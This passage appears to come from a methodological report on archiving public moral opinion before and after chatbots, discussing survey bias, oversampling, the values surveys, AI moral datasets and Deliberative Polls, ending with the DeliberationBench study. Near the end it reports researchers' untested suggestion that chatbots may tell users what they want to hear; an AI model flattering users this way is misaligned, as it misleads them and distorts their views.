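Weighting assumes that the young people who answered think like those who didn't. It can correct only for characteristics that researchers have measured. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. A US Census Bureau survey did weight by education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high in May 2021.

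A bias cancels out of a comparison between 2026 and 2036 only if it is the same size in both years. An archivist can't count on that, because the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points to 17 in about four months. The archive should therefore keep the unweighted answers, the weights and a full account of how it recruited people, so that a later researcher can correct both samples in the same way.

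### Who is missing

Psychologists have often recruited whoever was nearby, which has made their samples narrow. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites an analysis of leading journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96 per cent of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12 per cent of the world's population. The paper calls these societies WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and reports that people from them often gave unusual results, including in studies of fairness and moral reasoning. Researchers have since described societies where people give little weight to whether a wrongdoer acted on purpose.

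The imbalance has lasted. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, counted 1,293 samples in five British psychology journals from 2021 to 2023. About 68 per cent were Western, while Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together supplied 8.7 per cent. Another 13 per cent had no stated country, so later readers cannot tell whom those studies describe.

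Researchers dispute how much this distorts findings. The Many Labs 2 project repeated 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and found that only three of the effects differed significantly between WEIRD and less WEIRD countries. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, object that 39 per cent of participants were in the United States and that the rest were mostly students or online workers, so the project had little chance of detecting cultural differences. All three researchers who wrote the 2010 paper co-wrote this critique. Their own reanalysis used better measures of culture and barely changed the result, though it had to use the same narrow samples. An archivist therefore has no good grounds for assuming either that people in a Kenyan village would answer like people at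 a British university or that they would answer differently.

Even good national samples have gaps. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that, for a survey in May, interviewers worked only in English and Spanish, and the target population excluded people in institutions such as prisons. A refugee who speaks only Somali could not take part. Weighting cannot represent such people if nobody like them answered. The people building an archive have to pay for translators and interviewers, or state whom they left out.

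People without internet access are easier to reach. The panel that did well in the vaccine comparison gives tablets and an internet connection to members who lack them at home. But Bradley and colleagues report that these members made up about 5 per cent of the panel and typically only 1 per cent of respondents. Telephone calls and home visits may work better, though an interviewer's presence can influence answers to moral questions.

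People who cannot answer freely, such as citizens of a police state or someone whose husband is listening, are harder to help. They may appear in the sample and give a false answer, which is worse for the archive than a missing one. Paper forms and private rooms help, and a coin toss can too. Each person tosses a coin unseen, answers "wrong" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60 per cent answer "wrong", about 50 points come from heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 20 per cent. Answering "wrong" doesn't reveal a person's view, because the coin may have dictated the answer. But the method produces only a group percentage, and asking the same people for their reasons would remove the protection. Where honest answers are dangerous, the archivist should leave the question out and record why.

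### Describing a community of one in 200

Suppose a religious community makes up 0.5 per cent of a country. A random sample of 1,500 adults will contain about seven or eight of its members, which is too few to describe the community reliably. To describe it to within 5 percentage points, the archivist needs 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², or about 385 members. A simple random sample would have to include about 77,000 people to find that many.

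The alternative is an oversample, meaning extra respondents from the small group:

| Design | Community members | Margin of error for the community | Margin of error for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 at random | 7 or 8 | about 36 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,500 at random plus 400 members | about 408 | 4.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 77,000 at random | about 385 | 5 points | 0.4 points |

The 400 extra people add almost no precision to the national figure. The community makes up 21 per cent of the combined sample, so each member's answer has to count about one fifty-fourth as much as anyone else's. The effective national sample rises from 1,500 to only about 1,507, or to 1,515 if the original 1,500 people all came from outside the community. An archivist should therefore pay for an oversample only to learn about the group.

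The table assumes the archivist can pick 400 members at random, and finding them by calling random households would mean contacting about 80,000 people. For its May survey, Pew Research Center found additional Jewish, Muslim and Latter-day Saint respondents through other companies' panels, which had members' religions on file. It then dropped 407 people, about one in seven of those who answered, because their current religion did not match the one on file. Archivists without such panels often use congregation lists or ask members to introduce friends. Both methods are cheap, but they over-represent people with strong ties to the community and miss those who are becoming less involved.

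Real margins are also wider than the formula gives. The May survey included 525 Muslims, with a margin of 7.2 points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 4.3. With the same loss of precision, a margin of 5 points would require nearly 1,100 people.

### Counting heads or recording reasons

Suppose members of this community think a promise to a relative binds more strictly than a contract with a stranger, because no relative will go to court over it. This is a considered reason for condemning the laptop sale, and perhaps few other respondents would give it. It would barely affect a national percentage.

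Those who favour a headcount can reply that a reference point for public opinion has to give each person equal weight, or it stops describing the public. Extra room for minority traditions also gives the archivist power to decide which groups count as traditions. A well-documented sect with 300 members could look as important as a religion with millions of followers, and its scholars might present a tidier doctrine than most members hold.

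On the other hand, having few supporters doesn't make an argument weaker. A philosopher who uses the archive to test a principle needs the range of objections people have raised, and choosing people by headcount favours the common ones. Small communities are also more likely than large ones to lose a language or a line of teachers before 2076. If they do, the archive may hold the only record of their reasoning.

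The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish legal teaching compiled around 200 CE, preserves the opinions of lone dissenters although the law follows the majority. According to Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot*, this lets a later court rely on a dissenter's opinion if it finds that opinion acceptable. In *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 6*, Rabbi Judah instead says that if someone later claims to have inherited a teaching, others can use the record to show that it was the rejected view. An archive needs minority views for both purposes. Readers in 2076 may be persuaded by a minority argument about promises between relatives, and they may also need to refute someone who claims that everyone in 2026 accepted it.

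An archive should keep two separate records. One should report national percentages, with each group weighted by its share of the population. The other should set out each tradition's reasoning at whatever length it needs and estimate, from an oversample of the tradition's members, how many of them accept it.

### Rulings, oral teaching and field notes

Some traditions already produce something close to a full record. A responsum is a rabbi's written answer to a question about Jewish law, and a fatwa is a Muslim jurist's opinion on a question put to them. Many include the circumstances of the case and the reasons for the answer, and they can draw distinctions that a survey would miss. Islamic jurists, for example, commonly sort acts into obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked and forbidden. If a survey offers only "wrong", "not wrong" and "can't decide", a jurist who considers the laptop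 sale permitted but disliked can't answer accurately.

These collections need careful labels. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) separates the established rulings of the four main Sunni schools of law from fatwas, which respond to a particular context. An archivist who files a fatwa for one family in hardship as "the Islamic view" leaves out the hardship that explains the ruling. There may also be no single Islamic view to record. Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) drew on 38 legal texts from seven Sunni and Shi'i schools for *IslamicLegalBench*, and stress that one question can have several valid answers depending on a school's method. They warn that collections built from a single source of fatwas could create a "legal monoculture". Each entry should therefore name the jurist, the school, the date and the questioner's situation, and the archive should include entries from several schools.

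Even a well-labelled collection shows only what jurists ruled, which may differ from what believers think. People rarely ask a jurist about matters they consider obvious, and publishers tend to choose striking cases. A ruling also states what the law requires, which may not match the jurist's own moral judgment. If the jurist is alive, the archivist can ask about both.

Oral teaching needs a sound or video recording, because a transcript loses tone and hesitation. The archivist should note who spoke, who was listening, the occasion and from whom the speaker learned the teaching. A proverb is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to ask for a real dispute in which someone used it and another to which it would not apply. Several tellers should explain the same teaching separately. Some teachings are not for outsiders, and a community may have rights over recordings that no single member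 can sign away.

Ethnographic files, the notes and reports of anthropologists who lived with a community, may be the only record of how people there settled moral questions. They can also preserve differences that a regional label hides. Henrich and colleagues mention that the Etoro and the Kaluli, neighbouring peoples in New Guinea, have conflicting rules for male initiation, and that the Etoro find the Kaluli practice disgusting. But field notes mix what people said with what the anthropologist concluded, and they may present the views of a few talkative informants as everyone's. An archivist should mark quotations and interpretations separately and use the date of the fieldwork, which can be decades earlier than the book's.

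### Who speaks for a tradition

Office-holders are the obvious spokespeople, but they may all be old, male or appointed by a government. To find others, the archivist can ask members in the oversample whom they would consult about a difficult moral question, and then interview the people they name most often. The archivist should also separately examine the answers of women, young people and those who seldom attend, since their advisers may never reach the top of the overall list. Former members can explain objections that current ones prefer not to voice. Each entry should state why the person was chosen, whether for their office, their training or their neighbours' trust, and present the view as theirs alone.

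Common ways of cleaning data remove internal dissent. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), in *JETHICS*, built a set of about 78,000 Japanese moral examples for testing AI models. Three or four people checked the label on each example, and the researchers discarded examples on which the checkers split. That is reasonable for a test that needs an answer key, but in an archive it would delete the questions that divided a society, and a later reader would see a consensus that never existed. The Mishnah again offers a better model. It records that Akavia ben Mehalalel disagreed with his colleagues on four rulings, and that he refused to retract them when his colleagues offered to make him head of the court in return.

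An oversample will not capture much of this dissent. If a tenth of the 408 community members belong to a reform movement, the archive will include only about 41 of them. Percentages for that group would have a margin of error of 15 points, so long interviews with its members would be more useful.

### Translation

Even an accurate translation can change a moral question. Chinese and Arabic have different words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, so whoever translates the case about the laptop has to decide which kind of uncle the buyer is. In one example from the Japanese set, someone throws a stone into what the English version calls a "donation box". The Japanese word means the offering box at a shrine or temple, and an English reader would probably miss that the act disrespects the place.

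Categories cause similar problems. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) compared English and Chinese moral dilemmas using a standard list of moral concerns. The category "authority" gave odd results because the English cases mostly involved families and the Chinese ones mostly institutions. They had to split it into duty to family and duty to institutions, which Confucian ethics treats as separate virtues. If an archive had stored only a score for "respect for authority", researchers could not make that correction later.

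Contributors should answer in the language they know best, and the archive should keep their original words. Two translators can work separately, recording where they disagree and noting any term that has no close equivalent. To test whether a translated question keeps its meaning, the archivist could give each version to a random half of a bilingual group. However, earlier experiments that Li and colleagues cite found that people sometimes judge differently in a foreign language, often favouring the option with the better overall result. The group therefore needs to consist of people who grew up speaking both languages, and a small community may have few of them.

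## Using surveys that already exist

Researchers studying what people thought before chatbots have to rely on records saved from that time. The largest collection comes from two linked programmes, the European Values Study and the World Values Survey. Their records contain little more than a question, a verdict and a date, but they cover more countries and years than any other moral survey.

### The two values surveys

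A group of academics started the European Values Study in 1981 to find out whether Europeans shared moral and social values, and whether those values were changing. *The European Values Study 2017* (Luijkx, Jónsdóttir and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first round covered 16 countries and that others followed in 1990, 1999, 2008 and 2017. The World Values Survey, founded by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, grew out of it and has completed seven waves. *Integrated Values Surveys 1981-2022*, from GESIS, the German institute that archives the European data, explains how to merge the two. The merged file contains 666,907 interviews from 466 surveys in 118 countries and territories. Almost every survey drew new people, so the file shows how populations changed but not how individuals did.

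In the latest completed wave of the World Values Survey, interviewers read out 19 acts and asked whether each could "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". People answered from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The acts include dodging a bus fare, abortion, euthanasia and terrorism. None involves breaking a promise, so none can be compared with the laptop sale. The items are also abstract, so people may have had different cases in mind. Interviewers didn't ask for reasons.

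The interviewer also doesn't offer "don't know" as an option. For the United States in 2017, where people answered online or by phone, the World Values Survey (2024) lists only two "don't know" answers among 2,596 to the question on homosexuality. About 17 per cent chose 1, 17 per cent chose 5 and 35 per cent chose 10. Fewer than 5 per cent chose 6, although 5 and 6 are equally close to the middle of the scale. Some of the people who chose 5 probably had no view, but a later reader can't tell which ones.

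### Who answered, and how

Both programmes now aim for probability samples. The World Values Survey targets an effective sample size of 1,200 per country, with 1,000 for countries of under 2 million people and 1,500 for very large or diverse ones. The rules of the European Values Study (2020) forbid interviewers from replacing someone they can't reach with someone easier to find. Interviewers must visit at least four times, including once after 6 pm and once at a weekend, and supervisors check a tenth of the interviews for fraud.

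Earlier sampling rules were looser. According to the European Values Study's *EVS Methodology*, some countries used quotas before 2008, with interviewers looking for set numbers of, say, young women and taking whoever agreed. The World Values Survey (2013) allowed quotas within small, randomly chosen areas when a full random sample cost too much. A change in answers between 1981 and 2022 may therefore be partly due to better sampling.

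Countries have since moved away from the hour-long interview at home because response rates have fallen. Luijkx and colleagues describe trials of web and paper questionnaires in six countries in 2017. Four of the six gave some people a shorter version with two of the four thematic blocks, so about half of those people were not asked the questions on religion and morality, at least at first. An analyst who mistook these gaps for refusals would conclude that people were reluctant to discuss morality.

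The two programmes also have different rules about translation. The European Values Study requires a version in every language spoken by at least 5 per cent of a country's population, while the World Values Survey sets the threshold at 15 per cent. In Slovakia, people could answer the European survey of 2017 in Slovak or Hungarian, but the world survey of 2022 only in Slovak. In India, interviewers worked only in Hindi.

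### The last measurement before chatbots

The European Values Study (EVS) and the World Values Survey (WVS) agreed on a common core of questions for their latest completed round. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* combines the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. A separate catalogue entry for the same file, under the same title, lists 13 shared moral questions, on topics including bribery, divorce, suicide and the death penalty.

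Fieldwork for this file ended by 7 September 2022 everywhere except India. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, so the file is a natural last measurement before chatbots came into wide use. The Indian interviews took place in June and July 2023, despite the dates in the file's title, so anyone who needs answers from before ChatGPT should leave India out.

The survey was done much closer to ChatGPT's release in some countries than in others. Americans answered in April and May 2017, five and a half years before the release. If American acceptance of euthanasia was already rising by one percentage point a year, a survey in 2025 could find a rise of eight points even with no effect from chatbots. Researchers can estimate such a trend from earlier waves, but they have to assume that it would have continued without chatbots.

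Britain, the Netherlands, Czechia and Slovakia are better placed because each took part in both programmes, once in 2017 or 2018 and again in 2022. They therefore have two recent readings from before ChatGPT's release, the second less than a year before it. Part of any change in Britain could come from a switch in survey method, because all the 2018 interviews took place face to face, while some people in 2022 answered online or by post. The Czech and Slovak teams used face-to-face interviews both times.

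The next wave can't serve the same purpose, because the answers alone won't show which of them a chatbot influenced. Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* dates the wave's start to January 2024, when the public had been using ChatGPT for more than a year, and the organisers planned to continue until 2026. The new European round started even later, with the first country beginning fieldwork in December 2025, according to European Values Study's *Survey 2026*.

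This wave will still be valuable as a measurement of opinion after chatbots arrived. The European Values Study and the World Values Survey Association agreed in 2023 to keep a common core and publish a joint file for 2024 to 2028. Researchers will be able to compare it with the 2017–2022 file, country by country. The comparison will show how far opinion moved while chatbots spread, but the two files alone can't separate the effects of chatbots from those of the wars, elections and inflation in the same years.

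### The Dutch panel

Researchers in the Netherlands have asked some members of the LISS panel the same questions more than once. The panel's members come from randomly chosen households and fill in online questionnaires every month. CentERdata's *World Values Survey* (2014) reports that 1,901 of 2,479 selected members answered in December 2012. They rated 15 acts, all of which appear again in a later questionnaire. The survey also recorded how long each person took, whether anyone else was present and whether the questions had made the person think. Most surveys record less about the conditions in which people answer.

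For the next wave, the Dutch team selected 555 people who had taken part in 2012 and 2,300 who had not, according to the World Values Survey Association's *Survey Methodology Report*. About 75 per cent of the combined group answered. GESIS dates the second round of fieldwork to 3–25 January 2022. The project's own page, Boukes's *World Value Survey*, lists the panel's three dates as 2012, 2020 and 2026, but 2020 is when the project began.

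The correct date makes the panel more useful because it puts the second measurement ten months before ChatGPT's release. Researchers can compare how much people's answers changed over the nine years before it with how much the same people's answers changed over the next four. Ordinary surveys can't show this because they question different people each time. If acceptance of euthanasia rises between two of them, people may have changed their minds, or older opponents may have died and been replaced by younger supporters. Each LISS member also has a permanent code, so researchers could link their moral answers to any answers they have given about AI use.

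The sample will be small. If three quarters of the 555 answered in 2022 and three quarters of those answer again in 2026, about 310 people will remain. If half of them use chatbots regularly, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be about 11 percentage points, so the panel could detect only a large effect. Because each person answers only once per round, much of the apparent change will be ordinary wavering. But wavering should affect both intervals about equally, so a clear acceleration after 2022 would still be informative.

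Age is a harder problem. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi measured general values, such as achievement and conformity, rather than moral verdicts. They followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and found that mainly Millennials changed their values. Younger adults probably also use chatbots more, so researchers should compare users with non-users of the same age, or they may mistake changes that come with being young for effects of chatbots.

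### Whether a question keeps its meaning

All these comparisons assume that a question means the same thing in different places and years, which researchers call measurement invariance. In King's College London's *Social attitudes in the UK and beyond*, for example, the share of people who call homosexuality justifiable ranges from 2 per cent in some countries to 60 per cent or more in others. Much of that gap is surely moral disagreement, but some of it may come from people understanding the question differently.

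The questionnaire lists homosexuality as one of several "actions". Someone who reads it as a sexual act can say how often the act is justified, but someone who reads it as an orientation may think there is nothing to justify, and could answer 10, 5 or not at all. If the first reading was common in 1981 and the second in 2022, average scores could have changed even if attitudes to gay people hadn't.

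To test for this, researchers need several questions about the same attitude. They treat each answer as the product of a hidden attitude:

*answer = starting point + slope × attitude + chance*

They then estimate the starting points and slopes separately for each country or year. *Can We Compare Attitudes Towards Crime Around the World*, which urges researchers to run such tests routinely, distinguishes three levels:

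- Configural invariance means that the same questions go together everywhere.
- Metric invariance means that the slopes also match, so a given difference in attitude produces the same difference in answers.
- Scalar invariance means that the starting points match too, so people with the same attitude give the same answer on average.

Suppose the slope is 0.7 in two countries, but the starting point is 1 in one and 3 in the other. Two people with an attitude of 6 on a ten-point scale, one in each country, would typically answer 5.2 and 7.2. A researcher could still compare people within each country, but one who compared national averages would find a two-point difference in morals where none existed.

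An item can't be tested this way without related questions. The 2012 Dutch questionnaire includes some about homosexuality: whether gay men and lesbian women should be free to live as they wish, whether it is shocking when two men kiss in public, and whether the respondent would object to homosexual neighbours. If these are asked again in 2026, researchers can check whether people who answer them the same way still give the same score on the "justifiable" item. Most of the other acts have no related questions. The archivist's best remedy is to ask some respondents what they took the question to mean, and to save their answers.

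### Field notes and a website

Other researchers have compared moral views across cultures without a survey. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for judgments about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. No chatbot influenced these accounts, and some describe ways of life that no longer exist. But most passages are anthropologists' summaries, and few record the judgment of an identifiable person. The researchers also looked only for judgments about cooperation, so their results can't show what else each society praised or condemned.

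The Moral Machine, whose creators published their results in 2018, was a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, for instance two children or three pensioners. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) puts the total at 40 million decisions. No survey comes close to that, but visitors chose whether to take part, and the size of the collection doesn't correct for that, just as size didn't in the Facebook vaccine survey. Visitors also had to pick one outcome, so the data don't show when they had no preference.

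Goel and colleagues used only decisions from visitors who had also filled in a survey about themselves, which left 5.4 million, or fewer than one in seven. They trained a small model that correctly predicted 77 per cent of the choices in a held-out set. Adding a pregnant woman to one group raised the predicted probability that a visitor would spare that group by about 12 percentage points, and adding a criminal lowered it by about 10. These effects don't show whether visitors thought that criminals deserve less protection or that other people would be safer without them.

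### Collections built for AI

Around 2020, AI researchers began collecting moral judgments to test and train language models. ETHICS, the test set that Machidon and colleagues used, has more than 130,000 short scenarios. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) describes how the makers of ETHICS hired English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Several people labelled each scenario, and the makers discarded ambiguous ones, for example when fewer than four of five people agreed. Longer cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the makers kept only those on which voters largely agreed. As with the Japanese test set, discarding disputed cases makes people look more united than they were.

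The Commonsense Norm Bank merges ETHICS with several other collections and has about 1.7 million judgments. It uses templates to rewrite the originals as questions and answers, and it adds generated, logically paired statements for the yes-or-no items. If a worker said that it is rude to quit a job without notice, the bank might also contain a rejection of the claim that it is polite. The worker would probably agree with that rejection but was never asked about it. Anyone who wants to use an entry as evidence of what a person thought has to trace it back to the original collection.

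The makers released the bank to describe what participants thought, not to set a standard of right and wrong. Even so, in 2026 Alizadeh and colleagues used samples from both collections as answer keys for language models. A historian could instead use the collections as a record of what some English-speaking internet users considered obvious shortly before chatbots spread, and of what AI researchers of the time accepted as moral knowledge.

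The table compares what each source offers a later reader.

| Source | Dates | Sample | Moral content | Reasons recorded | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Values Study | 1981–2021; new round from December 2025 | National samples, all random since 2008 | Acts rated from 1 to 10 | No | Free for non-commercial research; detailed files only at a secure centre |
| World Values Survey | 1981–2022, India 2023; new wave from 2024 | National samples, some with quotas | 19 acts in the latest completed wave | No | Free for non-commercial use |
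| Joint file | 2017–2022, India 2023 | 156,658 people, 92 countries and territories | 13 shared acts | No | Free from either programme |
| Dutch panel | 2012, 2022, 2026 | 555 people from 2012 selected again in 2022 | 15 repeated acts | No | LISS data archive |
| Curry and colleagues | Field notes of many dates | 60 societies | Seven kinds of cooperation | Sometimes, in the anthropologist's words | Ethnographies mostly in a subscription library |
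| Moral Machine | Before late 2018 | Self-selected website visitors | About 40 million forced choices | No | Open to researchers |
| ETHICS | About 2020 | Paid online workers and Reddit users | Over 130,000 scenarios, ambiguous ones removed | No | Public download |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | About 2020–2021 | Mostly paid online workers | About 1.7 million reworded judgments | Rarely, as short rules of thumb | Released for research |

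## Recording judgments reached by deliberation

People taking a values survey judge one act after another, without new information or discussion. A Deliberative Poll asks a random sample the same questions twice, before and after participants study balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised it in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have since run more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

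The final answers better qualify as considered judgments than ordinary survey answers do, because the participants have had information and time to think. The first answers record the participants' starting judgments, which may affect their final ones.

### The steps of a Deliberative Poll

The Meta Community Forum is a series of Deliberative Polls that Meta, the owner of Facebook, has held with Fishkin's lab. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the forum of 28 and 29 October 2023, which asked people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. In the United States it went like this:

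1. The polling company YouGov interviewed 4,082 people, and 1,357 of them said they would be interested in taking part.
2. The organisers invited 968 of these people and put the other 389 in a control group, which answers both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion.
3. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against each of 38 proposals.
4. Participants met by video in small groups. Software ran the queue of speakers, nudged people who had said nothing, stepped in when someone was uncivil and moved the group through the proposals.
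5. Each group drafted questions, and panels of experts with competing views answered them.
6. After the weekend, 393 participants and 238 members of the control group completed the second survey.

The 393 are fewer than one in ten of the people interviewed, and YouGov's panel consists of volunteers. Such a sample can't support Chang and colleagues' claim that the weighted results apply to each country's general population. America in One Room, a series of American Deliberative Polls that began in 2019, had a firmer basis for generalizing in its 2021 poll on climate and energy. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports that the poll's 962 participants and 661 controls came from the same probability-based panel.

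*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a smaller, more recent poll held in October 2025. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not chatbots. They considered AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use these systems. The national control group had 273 people and the Colorado control group had 67. Even with simple random sampling, the margin of error for a single percentage would be about 7 points for the national participants and 14 for those from Colorado.

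An archivist should save something from every stage:

| Stage | What to save | What it lets a later reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Selection method, numbers at each step, weights | Who dropped out, and whether a new sample is comparable |
| First survey | Exact questions, dates, each person's answers, including "no opinion" | Where people started |
| Control group | How the organisers chose it, and its answers to both surveys | Whether opinion would have moved without discussion |
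| Briefing | Papers and videos, earlier drafts, reviewers' names and comments | Which facts and arguments people met |
| Small groups | Recordings, transcripts, a code for each room and speaker | What people heard before they changed their minds |
| Moderation | Written rules or software version, and a log of every intervention | Whether the moderator steered the discussion |
| Expert sessions | Experts' names, recordings, questions asked and questions left out | Whose expertise people relied on |
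| Later surveys | The same questions, with dates | Which changes lasted |

The record should include answers that stayed the same after deliberation as well as those that changed. Chang and colleagues point out that someone who keeps an opinion after hearing the arguments against it has also reached a considered judgment.

Each survey should also ask about AI use. Between the two surveys in 2023, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent, so some people had tried a chatbot for the first time, as well as taken part in the group discussion, before they answered again.

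### Why the control group and the follow-up matter

People's answers change when someone simply asks them again. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared participants with controls in the 2023 forum and in a larger 2022 forum covering 32 countries. Among controls, who had discussed nothing, the variance of opinion (a measure of its spread) fell on at least 97 per cent of the questions in each forum, typically by 6 or 7 per cent. Without a control group, a reader would have attributed a similar fall among participants to discussion. Results among participants were less uniform, and in 2022 the variance rose on 28 of the 71 questions.

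Goyal and colleagues also measured what they call opinion mixing, the extent to which people change places relative to one another. Suppose Ana rates a proposal 8 out of 10 and her neighbour rates it 5. If they later give it 6 and 4, both have moved but Ana is still the more favourable. If the neighbour moves up to 9 while Ana stays at 8, they have swapped places. The measure, Kendall's τ, compares every possible pair of people:

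*τ = share of pairs who keep their order − share of pairs who swap*

In 2022, τ on the median question was 0.296 among controls and 0.248 among participants, so about 35 and 38 per cent of pairs swapped order. In 2023 the figures were about 31 and 34 per cent. All four percentages are somewhat too high because pairs who tied in one survey were ordered at random. Participants swapped more than controls on over 90 per cent of questions, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small compared with the swapping that happens without any discussion.

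Goyal and colleagues take the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered, but extra wavering would look the same. A third survey some weeks later would help distinguish the two, since people who had reconsidered should mostly keep their new positions.

The America in One Room poll on democratic reform included a third survey about three months after the discussions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up reports that support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions when they leave prison rose from 50 to 65 per cent, then slipped to 58. Support for the goal of "making sure everyone who wants to vote can do so" rose from 75 to 92 per cent, then slipped to 85. In both cases, just over half of the gain remained. Support for auditing a random sample of ballots rose from 57 to 64 per cent and stayed there. The summary covers only changes in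 policy support that were still significant after three months, so changes across the whole questionnaire may have faded more.

An archive should keep all three sets of answers. The set given right after discussion is probably the best informed, while the later set shows what people still thought once they were back among their usual friends and news sources. Some polls add a questionnaire on arrival, and Fishkin and Luskin's *The Academic debate* describes it as part of the method. It can show how far people's views moved before the formal discussions began, for instance because they read the briefing at home.

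### What transcripts add

Survey answers show a later reader which groups changed their views, and transcripts show what each group had heard. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Shaping Our Future, a 2021 event in which 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities discussed political, economic and climate reforms in 116 groups. They used OpenAI's language models to rate 6,232 statements on whether each one supported the proposal, offered examples or anecdotes, and brought in anything new.

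Group opinion shifted toward the views members expressed. When comments in one group were half a point more supportive than in another, on a scale from 0 to 2, average support for the proposal rose by about 0.8 points more on the 11-point survey scale. On average, 28 per cent of a group said nothing about a given proposal, and the support of these silent members rose by about 0.6 points more for the same difference in comments. The link between comments and opinion change was stronger where speakers backed up their views, but the novelty of the comments made no detectable difference.

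This is only a correlation. The event had no control group, and people who had already changed their minds while reading the briefing may have said so in the discussion. The result for silent members reduces that worry, because their own remarks can't explain it. Goyal and colleagues describe the pattern as people taking up "well-reasoned arguments", but a speaker could score well on their measure of justification by telling a vivid story with poor logic.

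For this reason, an archive needs the original words as well as any scores. Rating statements is also partly a matter of opinion. When four graduate students judged whether 40 statements supported the proposal, all four agreed on only 15. The model's ratings were then compared with each student's, and in 150 of 160 comparisons the model came at least as close as that student to the average of the other students. That is reassuring about the ratings of support, but the students did not check the scores for justification or novelty. Later researchers may also want to code the same statements for something nobody thought of in 2021, such as appeals to promises or to religious duty.

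Goyal and colleagues could not do the same analysis for the two Meta forums because the transcripts did not clearly match the survey questions. Organisers can avoid this problem by giving each proposal one code and using it in the briefing, the transcript and both surveys.

### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the opinion shifts recorded in earlier Deliberative Polls as a standard for judging whether chatbots influence opinion in a healthy way. People disagree about which way a chatbot should move opinion on a wealth tax, but they may agree that balanced information and discussion are a fair way to change minds.

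They took 65 proposals from four American polls: America in One Room's polls on tax and benefits (523 people), climate and energy (962) and democratic reform (582), and the American part of the 2023 Meta forum (393). They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked about them with one of six models and rated them again. About a quarter of the people, assigned at random, talked about travel instead. The conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's V3.1. Unlike the chatbots in most of the experiments on moral persuasion, they were not instructed to take a side.

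For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the original poll. Suppose support for a carbon tax rose by 1 point in a poll and support for nuclear power by 0.2. If the chats raised them by 0.5 and 0.1, the pattern would match even though the chats moved people half as far. The researchers found a positive association for both the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and the Meta ones (p = 0.01). Chance alone would seldom produce such a match, but the p-values do not show how close it was. They detected no association between the polls and the changes among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants enjoyed some much more than others.

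Disagreement shrank in the polls but not after the chats. The standard deviation of opinion fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats, although that rise was not clearly different from the one in the travel group. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this. It may also matter that people in a Deliberative Poll meet members of the other party, which people talking to a chatbot do not.

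Part of the contrast may come from how the polls measured change. In the 2023 Meta forum as a whole, Goyal and colleagues found that variance on the median question fell by 9.3 per cent among participants and by 5.8 per cent among controls. More than half of the participants' decline may therefore have come from answering the same survey twice.

In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, short chats with the models moved opinion, on average, in broadly the same directions as a weekend of discussion. The researchers say their findings suggest that the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects", meaning that they tend to improve people's beliefs, but the evidence doesn't establish that much. Two people can reach the same view in different ways, one after hearing how a neighbour lost a job and the other after reading a chatbot's fluent list of statistics. The match would also appear if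 the briefing papers and the models had drawn on the same policy research, including its mistakes. And because the poll results were public, the models may have been trained on them.

A Deliberative Poll also doesn't test truth, since a group of well-informed people can still be wrong. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a chatbot with better information than the briefing could rightly move people in the opposite direction from the poll, and would then score badly on the benchmark. They advise against training models to match it.

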